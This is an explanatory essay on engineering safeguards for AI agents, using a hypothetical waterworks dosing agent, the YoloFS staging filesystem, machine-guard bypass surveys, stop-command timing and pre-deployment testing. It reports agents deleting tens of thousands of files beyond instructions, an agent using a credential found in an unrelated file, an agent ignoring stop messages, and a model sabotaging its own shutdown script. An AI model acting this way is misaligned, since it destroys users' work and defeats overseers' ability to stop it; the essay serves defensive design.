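An instruction to the model such as "never exceed 3 litres an hour" fails all the tests of an interlock. It influences what the model writes but has no connection to the pump. It isn't independent, because the model that might produce the bad command must also apply the rule. It fails in the dangerous direction, because an agent that loses the instruction during a long session keeps operating without the limit.

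A filter that examines commands is better because it runs outside the model, but it still checks a command's wording rather than its effects. In one of the six coding agents that Zhong and colleagues compared, the filter has 122 rules and 5,600 lines of code. Even a list that long can miss some of the ways to delete a file. A sandbox limits a command's effects by confining the agent to certain files, but it doesn't protect those files, and it may block legitimate work that needs a file outside the sandbox.

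Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted service account. The operating procedure must then become permissions and checks that the agent cannot waive. For a waterworks, the table of forbidden actions in the agent's contract is only a starting point, because each prohibition needs a mechanism to enforce it.

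### Choosing a limit

The strongest limit is to give the agent no credential for the action. An agent that cannot log in to the alarm system cannot change an alarm, whatever it concludes about the user's wishes. The drawback is that a person has to make the changes instead. The limit also works only if the agent cannot get another credential that allows the action, and the PocketOS agent found one in an unrelated file.

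Where the agent needs some access, the receiving system can enforce a limit, as the waterworks' pump controller does. The limit applies to every command that passes through the controller, including those from a confused employee. However, somebody has to choose the right limit, and a fixed one will sometimes block a change that the plant needs. It also can't prevent a harmful setting within the permitted range.

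With delayed deletion, the agent can issue a delete command, but the system only hides the data at first and erases it after a set period, such as seven days. This uses extra storage and may conflict with a legal duty to erase personal data promptly. It also works only if somebody notices the harm in time, and some users in the file-misuse reports noticed it late or never.

With staged changes, the agent works on a copy, and a person must commit the result before it reaches the live system. The person can review the outcome, which is usually easier to judge than a list of commands. But the review takes time, and the live system may have changed since the agent made its copy. Staging suits configuration files and documents, but it would not suit a dosing agent that has to respond to changes in the river every few minutes.

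Two-person release blocks an action until two people have approved it from separate accounts. It offers the least certain protection of these limits because it depends entirely on human attention. If each person misses 40% of dangerous requests, roughly the rate among Yan's approvers, the pair would miss 16% if their errors were independent and 28% if the second person's were highly dependent on the first's. It also takes up two employees' time, so it makes sense mainly for rare, irreversible actions, such as changing the pump's maximum dose.

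### Staging file changes with YoloFS

After their study of file misuse, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that applies several of these limits. It sits between the agent and the computer's real files. When an agent changes a file, YoloFS writes the new version to a separate store and shows it to the agent as if the change had taken place. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS only marks it as absent. The real files stay unchanged until the user reviews and commits the changes.

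YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If the result looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. The abandoned changes stay in the record, so the user can still see what went wrong.

Undoing an agent's changes can't protect a password the agent has already read, so YoloFS controls access to sensitive locations in advance. The user sets a rule for a file or folder, such as "allow", "read-only", "ask" or "deny", and the rule applies to every command that tries to access it. If the rule is "ask", the command waits while YoloFS shows the user the exact file.

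YoloFS's design has the properties of an interlock. It acts on the file, regardless of how the agent phrased the command. It is independent of the agent because the operating system's kernel rejects any attempt by the agent to commit changes, approve its own requests or alter the rules. It also fails to a safe state, at least for access requests, because it refuses access if the user doesn't answer in time.

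The researchers first tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. A code formatter, for example, also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. OpenAI's Codex asked the user every time, but its prompt showed only the command, not the damage it would do. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in 8 tasks. In the other 3, it accepted the damage as intended, as when a deployment script deleted the source folder after copying it. Those changes were still staged, so the user could have rejected them.

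A second test checked whether this protection interfered with 112 routine tasks, each with a single operation such as copying or searching.

| System | Tasks completed | User decisions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code alone | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| GitHub Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

The hazardous tasks are a small sample that the researchers designed for this purpose. The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the damage was easier to spot than it would be among thousands of files. The claim that YoloFS prevented harm in all 11 tasks depends on a user rejecting the last 3 sets of changes, but no real users took part. This is the least certain part of the result, because approvers often miss dangerous requests. It is more persuasive that the same agent reversed 8 of 11 mistakes once it could see their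 effects, because it did so without extra prompting to look for damage.

YoloFS protects only files. It cannot recall an email or take chlorine back out of a tank.

### Interlocks for the waterworks agent

The waterworks can apply the same principles to equipment. To enforce the agent's contract, an engineer might specify these interlocks for pump 2:

| Hazard | Interlock | What happens if it loses power or signal |
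|---|---|---|
| One command sets an extreme dose | Pump controller refuses settings above 3 or below 0.5 litres an hour | Pump runs at a fixed rate that staff set by hand |
| Many small changes add up to a large one | Controller accepts at most one change every five minutes, each of up to 0.2 litres an hour | Pump runs at the same fixed rate |
| Chlorine is too high despite a permitted setting | Separate analyser stops the pump and closes the tank outlet at 1 milligram per litre | Outlet closes |
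| Agent changes a limit or an alarm | Settings change only with a physical key at the equipment | Settings stay as they are |

The agent makes 200 changes a day, or one every seven minutes on average, so the five-minute rule should rarely delay it. The physical key replaces the maintenance password that could disable both the controller and the analyser, because an agent can find a password in a file but can't turn a key.

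Choosing the safe state takes some thought. Simply stopping the pump whenever something fails would prevent an overdose, but the town would then receive water without enough disinfectant. That is why the controller falls back to a fixed rate. Closing the outlet is safe only while the town has other stored water to draw on, so it gives staff a few hours to act. (Stopping the agent itself is a separate problem from stopping the pump.)

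Every refusal should go into a log that somebody reads. If the controller refuses 20 commands in a week, the public is safe, but the agent has a fault that the interlock is hiding, as the Therac-20's fuses once did.

### How often people defeat machine guards

An interlock gives no protection while it is switched off. This has long been a problem in factories, where many machines have a switch that stops them when the guard door opens. Workers sometimes tape the switch down or fit a spare key so that the machine runs with the door open.

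*Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke et al., 2006) examines how often people bypass protective devices on machines in Germany. The study, conducted for the HVBG, then the federation of industrial accident insurers, drew on 940 questionnaires, about 65% of them from safety inspectors and company safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that people had bypassed almost 37% of these devices, temporarily or permanently. They attributed nearly a quarter of all accidents at work to this, and thought about a third of companies tolerated it.

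When respondents were asked an open question about why guards were defeated, 43% of their answers concerned time or output: faster work (22%), pressure of time or performance (14%), and higher output (7%). Inspectors also completed detailed questionnaires on 202 cases of defeated guards. In these cases, 58% of the machines dated from 1995 or later, so old equipment was not the main explanation.

The 37% figure is an average of opinions, not a count of devices. The researchers considered a full count impractical because the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 companies. Company safety specialists put the figure at just under a third. They might know their own plants best, or they might be reluctant to criticise them.

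A later survey by the German accident insurers' research institute, DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, gives a lower but still high figure. Between 2020 and 2022, the institute questioned 839 people, mostly safety specialists, who estimated that 27.2% of machines had a defeated guard, 17.2% for particular tasks and 10% permanently. The two surveys can't establish a trend, because the first covered protective devices in metalworking and the second covered machines in many industries. But if the 10% estimate is roughly right, guards across all these machines fail at least 1 in 10 times they are needed, however reliable their switches are.

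People also often bypass interlocks when they most need protection. In the later survey, 63.3% of respondents named fault-finding among the tasks for which people most often defeat guards, followed by setting up the machine (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). Half said that a manager had known of a defeated guard. Respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated guards in companies where managers had tolerated this at least once, and 22.9% elsewhere. Tolerance may encourage the practice, but managers in plants with many defeated guards are also more likely to come across one.

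### Removing the reason to bypass

*Machine safety* (2012), by KAN, the body that represents German occupational safety interests in standardisation, reports that many guards are bypassed because the machine has no safe way to do setup or find faults. A technician who has to see a tool move in order to adjust it can't do so if the tool runs only when the guard door is closed.

ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, makes designers responsible for addressing bypass. A 2007 amendment required them to prevent defeat "in a reasonably foreseeable manner" and noted that alternative operating modes can remove the temptation to defeat an interlock (ISO, 2007). The 2013 edition added an annex for evaluating the motive, according to the sensor maker SICK. For each task on the machine, the designer asks whether someone can do it with the guard working and what they would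 gain by defeating the guard. Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)* describes a process that begins with basic good design. If a motive to defeat the interlock remains, the designer should try to remove it, for example by adding a mode in which the tool moves slowly with the door open. The next step is to make defeat physically harder, with measures such as hidden switches or coded keys.

The German researchers quote an older European standard that defines defeating a device "in a simple way" as doing so by hand or with a readily available object, such as a screw, a coin or a piece of sheet metal. A draft amendment from 2005 added spare keys and common tools. For an AI agent, the readily available objects are the command line, a short script and any password in a file it can read, so an interlock that the agent can defeat with one of these would fail the test.

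### Controlling necessary bypasses

Some bypasses are legitimate, because technicians may have to test or repair a safeguard while the plant is running. IEC 61511, the process industries' version of IEC 61508, therefore allows controlled bypasses. A technician needs authorisation, usually a written permit that gives the reason. The plant sets a maximum time for the bypass and provides a substitute measure, such as a person watching a gauge. Staff log the bypass, and the control room displays it until somebody removes it.

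The arithmetic explains why plants take this trouble. If an interlock fails with probability q when it is switched on, and is bypassed for a share b of the time, the chance that it gives no protection when needed is

b + (1 − b) × q

With q at 1 in 1,000 and b at 1%, this is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 11 in 1,000. The bypass accounts for 10 of those 11 failures. It reduces the protection from the border between safety integrity levels 2 and 3 to level 1. One per cent of a year is about 88 hours, and staff would use up most of that by forgetting to switch the interlock back on over a long weekend.

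The calculation assumes that dangerous commands are no more likely during a bypass than at other times, which the German findings on fault-finding make doubtful. If a tenth of the dangerous commands arrived during the 1% of the time when the interlock is bypassed, the interlock would not stop about 101 in every 1,000 of them.

A substitute measure during bypasses restores much of the lost protection. If a technician watches the pump during every bypass and misses 1 overdose in 10, the overall share of overdoses missed is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 2 in 1,000.

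At the waterworks, the same formula gives a limit on bypass time. The pump controller, which fails 1 time in 100, works alongside an analyser and a hand test that each fail 1 time in 10. To keep overdoses to one in 10,000 years, the controller can be failed or bypassed on at most 1.37% of demands. Its own failures account for 1%, so it can be bypassed for about 0.37% of the year, or 33 hours. With the technician watching, the limit rises to about 360 hours.

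When an AI agent runs the pump, a simpler substitute for an interlock that is off is for the control system to withdraw the agent's permission to change anything. Staff can then run the pump by hand until the work is finished, and the agent can't make a change that the interlock would have needed to stop. The agent must also have no way to request, approve or extend a bypass. YoloFS automatically keeps part of the necessary log by recording each change to its access rules, and it shows these changes to the user at the final review.

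### Switching off an AI agent's permission checks

Users of coding agents bypass safeguards without any of these controls. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Standing rules can have a similar effect. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent. A user who writes such a rule to avoid a prompt about one harmless script also authorises every other script in that language, including one that deletes everything.

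These figures look worse than those for machine guards, but the two are only loosely comparable. A permission prompt is not an interlock, and clicking "don't ask again" once is much less serious than permanently disabling a guard. Some of the sessions without prompts may run in disposable environments where an agent can do little harm. But if dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions, even a perfect approver would miss a quarter of them. An approver who missed 10% of the dangerous commands they were asked about would miss 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1, or about a third overall.

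Anthropic now limits the damage in two ways. Claude Code ignores the broadest advance approvals when its automated classifier is on, so the classifier still checks the commands they cover. The classifier is also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. Users can still switch to a mode without the classifier or run the command themselves, so these limits restrict the agent more than the user. That may be reasonable on a programmer's own computer, but a single employee at a waterworks should not be able to switch off the protection for a whole town.

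### Whether strict interlocks cause bypassing

One objection to stricter interlocks is that they will only lead to more bypassing, and there is good evidence for part of this. Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, an article with the German accident insurers, attributes most defeated guards to protection that does not fit the work, which operators therefore experience as harassment. Similar cases occur with AI agents. One user in the study by Zhong and colleagues switched off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

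The formula for bypass time shows when the objection holds. Suppose a strict interlock fails on 1 demand in 1,000, but staff find it so inconvenient that they bypass it 5% of the time. It gives no protection on about 51 demands in 1,000. Suppose a looser interlock fails on 1 demand in 100, but staff bypass it only 0.5% of the time. It gives no protection on about 15 demands in 1,000, so it is safer even though the failure rate on its data sheet is ten times higher.

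This is an argument against interlocks that obstruct ordinary work, which are not necessarily the strictest ones. In the later German survey, 45.4% of respondents said that people often or constantly defeat movable guards such as doors. Only 14.9% said the same of devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when somebody reaches in and interfere less with the work. YoloFS is a similar case, since it holds back every change to a file but required fewer than half as many decisions as Claude Code alone. Even in companies where managers had not tolerated defeated guards, respondents estimated that guards were defeated on 22.9% of machines, so discipline is unlikely to make up for a design that doesn't suit the work.

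At the waterworks, the pump's limit of 3 litres an hour might be too low after heavy rain, when dirty river water needs more chlorine. If the only remedy is to disable the controller, staff will eventually do so, perhaps at night and without telling anyone. The engineer could instead provide a storm mode with a limit of 4 litres an hour. The duty manager would turn it on with a key, staff would test a sample every hour, and the mode would end after 12 hours. The controller would still block extreme doses. If the log showed that staff asked to exceed the 4-litre limit several times a year, the engineer would have to recalculate it.

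## Making the stop command work

An interlock blocks only the hazards that somebody foresaw. For the others, a plant needs a way for a person to stop the agent. An engineer would treat this override as a safety function with a time limit, because it prevents harm only if

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(stop) < t(harm)

The first four terms are the times the person takes to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose a response and carry it out. The fifth is the time the system takes to stop after receiving the command. The right side is the time between the start of the dangerous action and the harm, which process engineers call the process safety time. A better stop button shortens only t(act), which is rarely the longest term. The operator in the Tempe crash looked up about a second before the impact, too late for any button to help.

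### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. He later removed the post, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* treats the story as an allegation. The details are at least technically plausible.

According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the case, the developer was working on software that analyses stock options. He told the agent to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven repair jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding the test copy, which contained 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to his working files. While clearing out the old copy, the agent followed the pointers and deleted the files they led to. It deleted about 55,550 files in total, of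 which it was meant to delete only about 7,300. It also destroyed the file contents and history stored in Git, the program that records earlier versions of a project, so Git could still list thousands of file names but not restore the files.

At a steady rate, 48,000 files in 103 seconds is about 466 a second. Suppose the developer had been watching and took 20 seconds to stop the agent, which would be quick. He would have lost

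466 × 20 ≈ 9,300 files

and saved about four fifths of his work. In fact the agent told him only when it had finished, with a message that began by asking him to stop and read. Without an earlier warning, t(notice) alone was longer than the whole incident.

If he could tolerate losing 100 files, he had about a fifth of a second. Only software can respond that fast. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated monitors that either halt an agent or call a person, and argues that the need for them grows with the stakes and with how hard an action is to reverse. The report warns that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm people with alerts or miss critical failures. Even a monitor is too slow for some actions. Notebookcheck's *AI coding agent rips through startup's entire production database in 9 seconds* describes how the PocketOS agent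 deleted a database with a single request to the cloud provider. Once the provider had accepted that request, stopping the agent would not have prevented the deletion.

The alternative is to lengthen t(harm). If the computer had allowed only one deletion a second, a 20-second response would have limited the loss to 20 files, and deleting all 48,000 would have taken more than 13 hours. However, the 7,300 legitimate deletions would have taken two hours. Copies kept elsewhere give more time with less delay to legitimate work. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a series by a company that sells tools for isolating software, describes an agent that deleted between 15,000 and 27,000 family photos and bypassed the computer's Trash. This deletion was as fast as the developer's, but the owner recovered the photos because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days.

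### The same budget at the waterworks

Suppose an extreme chlorine dose gets past both the pump controller and the analyser that should close the tank outlet, and the overdosed water takes 90 minutes to reach the first customers. A second chlorine meter, which the agent cannot adjust, raises an alarm. Using invented times, this example compares a shift when the operator is on site with a night when the operator is on call at home.

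| Stage | Developer watching the files | Waterworks, operator on site | Waterworks, operator at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 8 seconds | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Understand | 6 seconds | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Decide | 3 seconds | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Act | 2 seconds | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| System stops | 1 second | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| **Total** | 20 seconds | 50 minutes | 95 minutes |
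| **Time before harm** | 0.2 seconds | 90 minutes | 90 minutes |

During the day the override has 40 minutes to spare, but at night it comes five minutes too late because the operator has to drive to the plant. A remote control that can close the outlet but not open it would solve this. An intruder could use it to cut off the water, but not to poison anyone.

During the day, noticing and understanding the problem take up most of the time budget. If the agent could change the meter's alarm setting, t(notice) would have no upper limit and the other figures would be irrelevant. The understanding stage includes testing the water by hand, which an operator will want to do before cutting off a town's supply based on one meter.

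The decision to rely on a person should depend on how often the total time exceeds 90 minutes, which an average doesn't show. The only way to find out is to run unannounced drills at different hours. If 2 drills in 20 run late, the override fails about 1 time in 10 from lateness alone, not counting errors such as misreading the meter or closing the wrong valve. Nuclear regulators are more cautious. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation generally expects new plants to need no human action for about the first 30 minutes after a fault.

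Human override is therefore a credible safeguard at this waterworks when somebody is on site, an independent instrument raises the alarm, and drills have confirmed the times. The utility might then assign it the customary failure probability of 0.1. If the same operator does both the override and the hand test, the utility can't take credit for the override on top of the credit it already takes for the test.

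### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show that an override can fail even with trained, alert pilots at the controls. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing 157.

Both aircraft had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down, for up to about ten seconds at a time. It used only one of each aircraft's two sensors, and on both flights that sensor gave a false reading. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with thumb switches on the control wheel, which moved the tail electrically. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they let go, MCAS started again. To stop it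 for good, they had to use two cutout switches between the seats, which disconnected the tail's electric motor.

In a September 2019 safety recommendation report, the NTSB examined Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the tail, immediately counter it with the normal controls, and follow a memorised procedure if it persisted. Boeing's engineers tested this in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would. They did not simulate the faulty sensor, which in the real flights also made the control column vibrate to warn of a stall and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots.

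The time allowance was also short. According to the final report by the majority staff of the US House transportation committee (2020), official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing therefore had a measurement suggesting that pilots could need more time than they had, but it did not change the design to allow for this.

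Indonesia's accident investigators found that the captain of the Lion Air flight countered MCAS more than 20 times with the thumb switches. He then handed control to the first officer, who did not counter it enough, and the aircraft dived. The crew never used the cutout switches. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. A day earlier, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. They used the cutout switches and landed safely, but they had help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

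After that crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded crews of the cutout procedure. The Ethiopian crew apparently applied it. According to the preliminary report by Ethiopia's investigators, the first officer called for the cutout about 35 seconds after MCAS first activated, and the next MCAS command had no effect. By then the tail was pushing the nose down, and the cutout had disconnected the thumb switches, the easiest way to correct it. The crew tried to move the tail with a hand wheel but could not. The aircraft was flying very fast, which makes the wheel much harder to turn. About two and a half minutes later, the thumb switches briefly moved the tail again, so somebody had evidently restored the power. MCAS then activated once more and the aircraft dived.

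The investigators disagreed about how much the second crew contributed to the crash. Ethiopia's final report attributes it to MCAS. The NTSB accepted that MCAS was a cause, but argued in its comments that the crew should have reduced engine power and used the thumb switches more fully before the cutout, and could then have recovered. Even if that is true, it is a weak defence of the design, because a safeguard that requires the right actions in the right order, within seconds and amid several misleading alarms, has a high probability of failure on demand.

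The redesign the FAA approved in 2020 relies less on the pilots. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and cannot push harder than the pilots can pull back with the control column.

### What an emergency stop has to do

Factories have had standard rules for stopping machines for decades, mainly in ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, and IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines. Under ISO 13850, one human action must be enough to trigger the stop, which must be available at all times and take priority over every other function. The stop must stay in force until somebody resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine. The thumb switches on the 737 MAX would not meet the requirement for a manual reset, because MCAS resumed five seconds after the pilot let go.

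ISO 13850 also forbids designers from using an emergency stop as a substitute for guards. A utility would make the same mistake if it removed the pump controller's limits because someone could always press stop.

IEC 60204-1 defines three ways of stopping. It applies to machines, so the right-hand column here is an analogy.

| Stop category | Machine | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off immediately | All access ends immediately, even with a change half made |
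| 1 | The machine brakes under power, then the power goes off | The agent's program gets a fixed time to finish or undo the current step, then all access ends |
| 2 | The machine stops but keeps its power | The agent pauses but keeps its access |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 2 is for ordinary pauses, because it leaves the power on and the machine can move again. Many "pause" buttons for AI agents are probably closer to category 2 than their users realise.

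The stop command also needs its own channel. If the agent takes orders through a chat window, a stop command typed there joins the same queue as other messages and fails when the chat software fails. At the waterworks, a key switch could disconnect the agent's network link at the pump controller, after which the controller would reject any command from the agent's account. The agent must have no way to operate or reset that switch.

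Finally, somebody has to test it, because a stop circuit may go unused for years. If dangerous faults occur λ times a year and staff test every T years, the average probability of failure on demand is about

λ × T / 2

provided that each test finds any fault there is. With one fault in 50 years, a yearly test gives 1 in 100 and a monthly test gives 1 in 1,200. The test should run from end to end: staff turn the key while the agent is working, then check that the pump ignores its next command. A light on a panel proves only that the light works.

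### When stopping is dangerous

A crane that lifts scrap with an electromagnet drops its load when the power is cut. Engineers therefore choose a safe state for each machine, the condition it should end up in after a stop. The crane should keep holding its load, and the waterworks pump should run at the fixed dosing rate that staff set by hand. The Ethiopian crew had no such state available, because the cutout left the tail wherever MCAS had put it.

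An agent is harder to stop safely, because its work often consists of several steps that are safe only together. Suppose the river turns muddy and the agent starts to raise the chlorine dose from 1.6 to 2.4 litres an hour. The controller allows at most 0.2 litres per change, so this takes four changes. If staff stop the agent after the second, the pump stays at 2.0 and the water may get too little chlorine, even though each change was within limits and the stop command worked. The stop command should therefore also switch the pump to its fixed rate and warn staff that the river has changed.

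An agent stopped halfway through moving a folder may leave some files in the new place, some in the old, and a few in neither. Keeping unfinished work separate prevents this. Databases do so by grouping changes into transactions, which take effect completely or not at all. Similarly, YoloFS, a filesystem built by Zhong and colleagues, stages an agent's changes so that a user who stops it halfway can discard them. Where changes aren't staged, a category 1 stop gives the program time to repair a half-finished move, but the time limit must be fixed in advance and the agent must not be able to extend it.

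Stopping an agent's main process may not stop the other agents it launched, the tasks it scheduled, or the scripts it left running in the background. Roughly 700 agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, and ending any one of them would have made little difference. The stop command should therefore remove access rather than end processes. If the agent and all its copies can reach the pump only through one account, disabling that account cuts them all off, including copies that nobody knows about.

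Even this can take time, because many systems issue tokens that remain valid until they expire, whatever happens to the account. With tokens that last an hour, t(stop) at the waterworks could rise from 5 minutes to 60, and the daytime total from 50 minutes to 105. The controller should check the account on every command and discard any commands still waiting in its queue. Before letting the agent start again, staff should list what it had running.

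### Asking the model and cutting its access

Typing "stop" to an agent asks the model to take no more actions, which works only if the model receives the message in time and complies. Summer Yue's three messages failed to stop her OpenClaw agent, but killing its processes worked. In the 48,000-file case, the message might not have reached the model in time. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a French account of the incident, a cleanup script that the agent had written deleted the files. While a script runs, the model is usually waiting for its result, so even an obedient model would not have stopped it. The program around the model would have had to kill the script.

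Not every accident involves disobedience. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on several cases in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the model tried to create a temporary folder by redefining the setting that points to the user's home folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This mainly happened when users had given the agent full access and turned off the sandbox. A sandbox could prevent such an error, but training a model to accept shutdown would not.

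Developers are nevertheless writing rules about how models should respond to being stopped. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes it as a 37-page document to guide development from 2027. The code would require models never to resist correction or shutdown, according to *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Any breach would count as a failure, even if a model ignored a stop command to finish its task. Microsoft invited public comments for six weeks and plans to train its models on the resulting code.

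The Future of Life Institute's *Pro Human AI Declaration* would, in separate rules, require powerful systems to have an off-switch that operators can use promptly and prohibit designs that resist shutdown. The distinction matters because an off-switch may be broken, or the agent may get around it.

Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI models, tested for the second kind of failure in May 2025. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs, even though it had been instructed to allow the shutdown. That model is now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. But the model could edit the script meant to stop it, a flaw that real systems may share.

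Let q be the probability that the off-switch is broken, r the probability that the model resists, and d the probability that a model which resists can defeat a working switch. The stop then fails with probability

q + (1 − q) × r × d

If q is 1 in 100, r is o3's 7 in 100, and d is one half, the stop fails about 4.5% of the time. If training reduces r to 1 in 1,000, the failure rate falls to about 1.05%. If the switch is out of the model's reach, d is zero and the failure rate is 1% however the model behaves.

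On these numbers, moving the switch out of reach achieves slightly more than training, and an inspector can verify it by tracing the wiring and account permissions. Nobody can verify r that way, because testers can only measure how often a model resists in staged shutdowns, and that rate may not hold for a longer task or the next version.

A behavioural rule is most useful where engineers can't be sure that d is zero, such as when an agent has broad access to a company's computers and may find a route they missed. It also helps with an orderly stop, because a model that accepts shutdown can use the seconds it has in a category 1 stop to undo a half-finished change and list the tasks it has left running, which the off-switch can't do. At the waterworks, staff should check that list against the control system's own records, and the key switch should cut the agent's access whether or not the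 list arrives.

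## Testing before deployment

The waterworks has assumed that its agent commits one violation in 1,000 dosing changes and one dangerous violation in 100,000. Before connecting the agent to a real pump, the waterworks can run it on a simulator and count the violations. Two weeks' worth of dosing changes would be enough to check the first rate, but checking the second would require more than four years' worth.

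### The rule of three

Suppose the agent makes n changes in a test, each with the same probability p of a violation, and the outcomes are independent. The chance of seeing no violations is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000 and n is 3,000, that chance is about 5%. An agent with that violation rate or a higher one would therefore commit at least one violation in at least 95% of such tests. This is what statisticians mean when they say that 3,000 changes without a violation support a rate below 1 in 1,000 "at 95% confidence".

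For any other number of trials, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take logarithms. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three requires 300,000 changes without a dangerous one to show, with 95% confidence, that the dangerous rate is below 1 in 100,000. At 200 changes a day, that would take 1,500 days.

The 95% means that an agent with a violation rate above the required 1 in 1,000 would fail this test at least 95% of the time. It isn't the probability that this agent is good enough, which also depends on what the utility had reason to believe beforehand. Even an agent with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of failing by committing at least one violation in 3,000 changes. The utility could instead allow one violation in about 4,700 changes, but it must choose that rule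 in advance. If it keeps testing until the results look acceptable, the 95% no longer holds.

Measuring the overall violation rate and then showing that fewer than 1 violation in 100 is dangerous does not reduce the number of changes the agent has to make in testing. By the same rule, the second step takes 300 violations, none of them dangerous. At one violation in 1,000 changes, the agent has to make 300,000 changes to produce 300 violations.

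### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers encountered this limit decades ago with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

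Developers usually fix each fault they find and test again, and a reliability growth model extrapolates from the lengthening gaps between failures. This process has diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the remaining ones cause failures only rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a command and control system whose estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold.

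Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer who starts with no opinion about a system should believe after it has run for a time t₀ without failure. The probability that it survives a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

so the chance of doing as well again is only 50%. After 3,000 changes without a dangerous violation, such an observer would give the waterworks a 4% chance of getting through the next year's 73,000. After 300,000 clean changes, the chance would be 80%. If the utility's assumed rate of 1 in 100,000 is right, the true chance is 48%. The distance between 4% and 48% shows how little a short test contributes and how much depends on the starting assumption.

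The best-known version of the argument is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report on self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock. It uses the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles as a benchmark. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would require 96 deaths, which would take the same 100 cars about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are some 70 times more common than deaths, so a few million miles would be enough for them.

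A fleet larger than 100 cars would cover the miles sooner. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, calculated that 100,000 cars driven for an hour on 250 days a year would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that rate, they would cover 275 million miles in about five months. But a fleet that size would consist of cars people had already bought, so the public would bear the risk while the evidence was collected. A hundred waterworks could pool 300,000 changes in 15 days, but the public would again bear the risk, and the result would be an average over a hundred rivers.

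A dosing agent needs less testing time than aircraft software because it acts rarely. Butler and Finelli showed that, for a given target, testing time falls as a system handles fewer inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing to meet their target, while one with a single input a day needs 16 months. If the waterworks' simulator takes ten seconds for each dosing change, it could test 300,000 changes in 35 days, and ten simulators could do so in three and a half days.

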